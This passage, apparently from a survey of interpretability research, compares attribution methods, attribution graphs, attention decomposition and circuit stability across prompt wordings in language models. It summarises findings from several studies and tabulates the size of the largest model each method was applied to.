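| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 → 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 → 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Conductance gives 6, the correct answer. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 1.5, by the total change, 8, which gives 12. It overestimates because it treats the activation as changing by 2 in every step, including the one where the slope was steep.

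Wu and colleagues proved that when an output is a plain sum of separate branches, conductance gives the higher score to whichever branch has the larger effect when patched. Integrated gradients sometimes ranks the branches in the wrong order. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in real networks, which aren't plain sums. They also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and looked for a circuit in each. The circuits matched one another at least as well when found with conductance as with integrated gradients, and often better.

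Conductance can still miss a boundary that falls entirely between two of the points where a program computes the slope. These points along the path also don't correspond to real text, since no token is halfway between "milk" and "cake".

The choice of method strongly affects which components a researcher finds. In five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same from layer to layer. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23. By comparison, the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. A list of components from one of these methods is therefore best treated as a set of candidates to patch.

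### What an attribution graph leaves out

Patching a whole MLP can show that it matters, but not which of its many functions was involved. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues trace individual features instead. Their replacement model uses a separately trained network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to rewrite the MLPs' outputs as sums of features.

The features don't fully reproduce the original model's activations, so researchers add error nodes for each prompt to supply what is missing. The replacement model then matches the original's activations on that prompt, but nobody can interpret what the error nodes contain. If much of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph leaves much of that answer unexplained.

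The graphs also treat the original model's attention weights as fixed, so they can show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why it attended to that position. This is a serious gap when explaining the effect of a changed word, because the change can only reach later positions through attention. Suppose one wording makes a head attend to "capital" and another makes it attend to "Australia". Comparing the graphs for the two wordings wouldn't explain why the head attended to a different word.

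Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of their checks are also weaker than they look. When they alter a feature, they hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

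Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap in attention. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ x(i) · y(j) · c(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

Here x(i) is the strength of feature i at the attending position, y(j) is the strength of feature j at the position it attends to, and c(i, j) is the head's fixed response to that pair of features.

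The researchers used this to explain a one-word change. Asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", but if "red" replaces "yellow" it answers "No". One group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Banana and yellow together raise the attention score in the first group and lower it in the second, while banana and red do the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

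To test this, they kept the yellow prompt but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so the explanation also applies to an edit with quite different content.

This is close to a full explanation, but the edit was easy to study because it changed the correct answer. A rewording with the same meaning gives researchers no obvious pair of opposing features to look for. The method explains each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete, so researchers have to search by hand for why other positions received less attention. They traced the answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War back to "correct answer" features on 1945, but error nodes hid part of how the model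 had recognised the right date.

When researchers alter some attention heads, others can also compensate. In an experiment on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads to change the output. When they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

### Can a graph predict the effect of other changes?

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether groups of features from one graph behave as their labels suggest. Reading a graph by hand takes about two hours, so they wrote rules that group features automatically by comparing how strongly each one responds to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, they sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "capital".

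They did this for all 50 US states, then weakened the groups for one state and strengthened those for another. If the labels are right, the model should name the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. Of the 49 swaps with Texas as the target, 40 worked with the automatic groups and 38 with groups that people had labelled.

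However, Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of up to seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a suitable strength when the usual one failed. The random features had the same advantages, so the labels do matter. But changing all the groups together was the best choice for only 15% of pairs, so one couldn't have predicted exactly which change would work. The success rate also fell to 18.9% when the task was to give a painter's first name.

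Researchers can also compare graphs between prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a test that used a 12-paragraph system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) and eight user questions, each meant to draw on one of the paragraphs. For each question, the researchers calculated each paragraph's share of the influence on the reply, then subtracted its share for a neutral request. The intended paragraph's share rose in every case. The comparison identifies the relevant text but not the computation that used it, and the instructions were written to be easy to tell apart.

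Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared graphs in a related way, but they kept the prompt fixed and edited the model's parameters. In one case, they edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then looked for features that differed between the graphs from before and after the edit.

Across 500 such edits, 94% of the features in the new graphs counted as newly appeared. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about related facts that they hadn't edited, such as the location of another landmark in Paris. They kept only the features that changed by more than 99% of those changes, which left 14%. Inserting the highest-ranked new features into the original model raised the score of the new answer more than inserting an equal number of features chosen for their influence alone. Their ranking was no better than ranking by influence alone for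 suppressing the old answer.

A comparison between two wordings would need a similar baseline, perhaps from rewordings that leave the answer unchanged. It would also have to handle a problem that Friedman and Song avoided. They identified each node by its feature and token position, and positions no longer match when a rewording adds or removes tokens.

### Explaining a shift by combinations of words

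The interactions that Qin and colleagues measured describe a shift in terms of the prompt's words, without looking inside the network. For a set of words S, the joint effect is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the log-odds of the correct answer when the other words are masked. For two words this is the four-term formula given earlier.

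One example is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from the right letter to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This suggests that the model stopped combining the negation with the right animal, which is more informative than knowing only that the answer changed.

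When templates led to different answers, about half of the larger effects reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar in both sign and size. But many effects are unstable even when the answer stays the same, so an unstable effect isn't necessarily the cause of a changed answer.

Qin and colleagues found that effects involving many words were the least stable, but some of that instability may come from the formula itself. The effect of two words combines four values of v, while the effect of ten words combines 1,024. If each value moved independently by about 0.1 between templates, the two-word effect would typically move by 0.2 and the ten-word effect by 3.2.

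The paper emphasises a theorem that the joint effects always add up to the model's output, whichever words are masked. This holds for any function, because there are as many effects as there are masked versions of the prompt, so it doesn't show that the network computes its answer from these combinations. The finding that the largest 3% to 5% of effects were enough to reproduce the outputs closely is more informative.

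The amount of computation required also limits the method. The question about eggs has 13 words, counting the options, and requires 8,192 masked versions. A 30-word question would require more than a billion. Researchers can reduce the number by merging related words or leaving out unimportant ones, and newer algorithms estimate the main effects without trying every version.

### Do different wordings use different circuits?

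Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, two models with fewer than 200 million parameters, came close to using a separate circuit for each prompt template, so explaining one shift may reveal little about the next. They tested the models on matching a verb to its subject, picking the right name and continuing with a larger number. For each of 1,000 prompts in various templates, they scored the connections between components and kept the most important ones.

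In GPT-2 small, the templates for matching verbs fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and the other model. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt favoured singular verbs when the researchers used it to intervene on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because there are endless ways to phrase a task.

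One proposed remedy is sparse training, which forces most of a model's parameters to be zero and tends to produce smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested such models on two simple coding tasks. As the models became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level. The sparser models may just have been reusing the same few components for both tasks.

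A different remedy makes circuits less dependent on the choice of example prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, search for a circuit in what remains, and keep only the components that nearly always reappear. They prove that, with high confidence, these components stay in the circuit after any

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

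changes to the dataset, where p is the chance of deleting each example, τ is the required rate of reappearance, and the brackets mean rounding down. If both are 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. But rewriting a whole dataset in a new template changes every example, far more than the guarantee covers.

### Evidence for a shared core

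Several other studies from 2026 found much more overlap between the model components used for different wordings. For example, Yang and colleagues reported a 73% overlap in task heads, and Feldhus and colleagues found a 67% to 75% overlap in circuits in Qwen2.5-7B.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, as the models worked through logical rules. It compared three templates and ranked the heads for ten roles, such as selecting a premise. At least three of the top five heads were the same across templates for all ten roles in Llama 3.1 and for seven in Qwen3. Lower-ranked heads varied more for some roles. The paper cautions that all three templates used the same sequence of steps.

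*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among features. Its graphs trace how an internal concept such as toxicity arises, whereas ordinary graphs trace the next token. The outer parts of the graphs differed, but the graphs shared a core of features, which became active early in the network.

They also found that a concept's strength and the predicted token can change separately. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features found only in the graphs for next tokens changed the predicted token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the concept's strength almost unchanged. Removing features found only in the concept graphs usually did the reverse. So a rewording might alter what a model represents without changing its next token, and a graph that starts from the token could miss that change.

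### Why do the studies disagree?

Differences in how the studies measure overlap explain only a small part of the gap. If two circuits of ten components each have seven in common, the overlap is 70% as a share of either circuit and 54% as a Jaccard similarity, but switching between these measures would not reduce a large overlap to nearly zero.

The choice of task doesn't explain it either. Li and Subramani included the task of picking the right name, which Wu and colleagues had also used. For each example, Li and Subramani calculated what share of its circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. With integrated gradients, this share was at least 50% for every task and model.

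Model size fits the pattern better, since the nearly separate circuits came from the smallest models. But Li and Subramani produced an equally large gap within the same models by changing the size of the units they counted. A typical example's circuit shared 89% of its components with the common circuit when they counted whole heads and MLPs, and 4% when they counted single neurons in the MLPs.

Both figures can be right because one large component has many functions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token. They split the head's score into contributions from earlier components along separate directions, then removed the largest contributions until the head stopped attending to that token. They applied this method to sentences such as "Anna and Tom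 went out, and Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna".

Their circuits also fell into groups by template, and heads received different signals in different groups. In GPT-2 the order of the names mattered most, while Pythia-160M was sensitive to smaller changes in wording. Across languages, the models reused the same components but often sent different signals between those components. Two wordings could therefore have the same list of heads even though the network processes them differently.

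The size of the units doesn't account for everything. Feldhus and colleagues counted connections, as Wu and colleagues did, but they found a large overlap. Their model was more than 40 times as large, and they reworded only the question, so either difference could explain the result. Testing the same templates with the same method on several sizes of one model family could separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did this.

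A stable circuit may also be too general to explain a particular shift. Li and Subramani used integrated gradients to find circuits of attention heads and MLPs for different tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of the overlap between circuits came from whole MLPs, which made up over 90% of the circuits in the Gemma 2 models. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their task but changed from one example to the next. To explain a single shift, it therefore seems better to compare the two prompts directly than to start from a published circuit for the task.

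### Reading the parameters without a prompt

All the methods so far need a particular prompt. If researchers could read a network's parameters like the code of an ordinary program, they might predict which edits will matter without running the model on any of them. Superposition makes the parameters difficult to read this way, even for someone who knows all the features.

The direct connection from feature i to a later feature j has the strength

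V(i, j) = r(j) · d(i)

where d(i) is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream and r(j) is the direction to which feature j responds. In superposition these directions overlap, so almost every pair has some connection, whether or not it is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the useless or harmful ones interference weights. In their more realistic toy models, these had much the same range of sizes as the useful ones, so one can't remove them by ignoring small values.

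Attribution graphs were largely a way to avoid having to account for every connection between a model's features. On any one prompt, most features are inactive and their connections have no effect, so the graph leaves them out. But a new word might activate some of those features, and a graph for the original wording would not show their connections.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified such weights in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The parameters become about 331 million weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

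For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections usually outweigh this one, so it has little effect on the probabilities, and any effect it does have makes the predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 1% of its value. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but many moderately effective weights were harmful.

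Even so, tens of millions of helpful weights remained. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the original model had parameters. They suspect that a better way of dividing the model into features would help more than a better way of removing weights.

The exact test also becomes impractical for large models, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gives up to 900 trillion pairs to check.

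### How large were the models?

The most detailed methods have mostly been limited to small models:

| What the researchers did | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Measured the effects of word combinations | Qwen2.5-72B | Qin and colleagues |
| Traced features for selected prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Explained attention through pairs of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Kamath and colleagues |
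| Compared circuits of components and of neurons | Qwen3-4B | Li and Subramani |
| Tested feature labels with thousands of swaps | Gemma 2 2B | Birardi and Paulo |
| Traced the signals behind attention in different templates | Gemma 2 2B | Franco and colleagues |
| Compared connections across templates | Pythia-160M | Wu and colleagues |
| Measured interference weights | A model with 2.9 million parameters | Turner and colleagues |

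Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Interpreting the parts may also get harder with size. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals they traced, then checked whether each description fitted better than chance. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 50% in Pythia-160M, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three.

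Hu and colleagues used patching on a larger open model, Qwen3-32B, and repaired some of the errors that rewordings caused, although replacing a single vector missed about a third of a rewording's effect. They restored the output of a whole attention block without identifying the features in it. The detailed feature-level explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly concern edits that should change the answer, such as replacing Dallas with Oakland or yellow with red.
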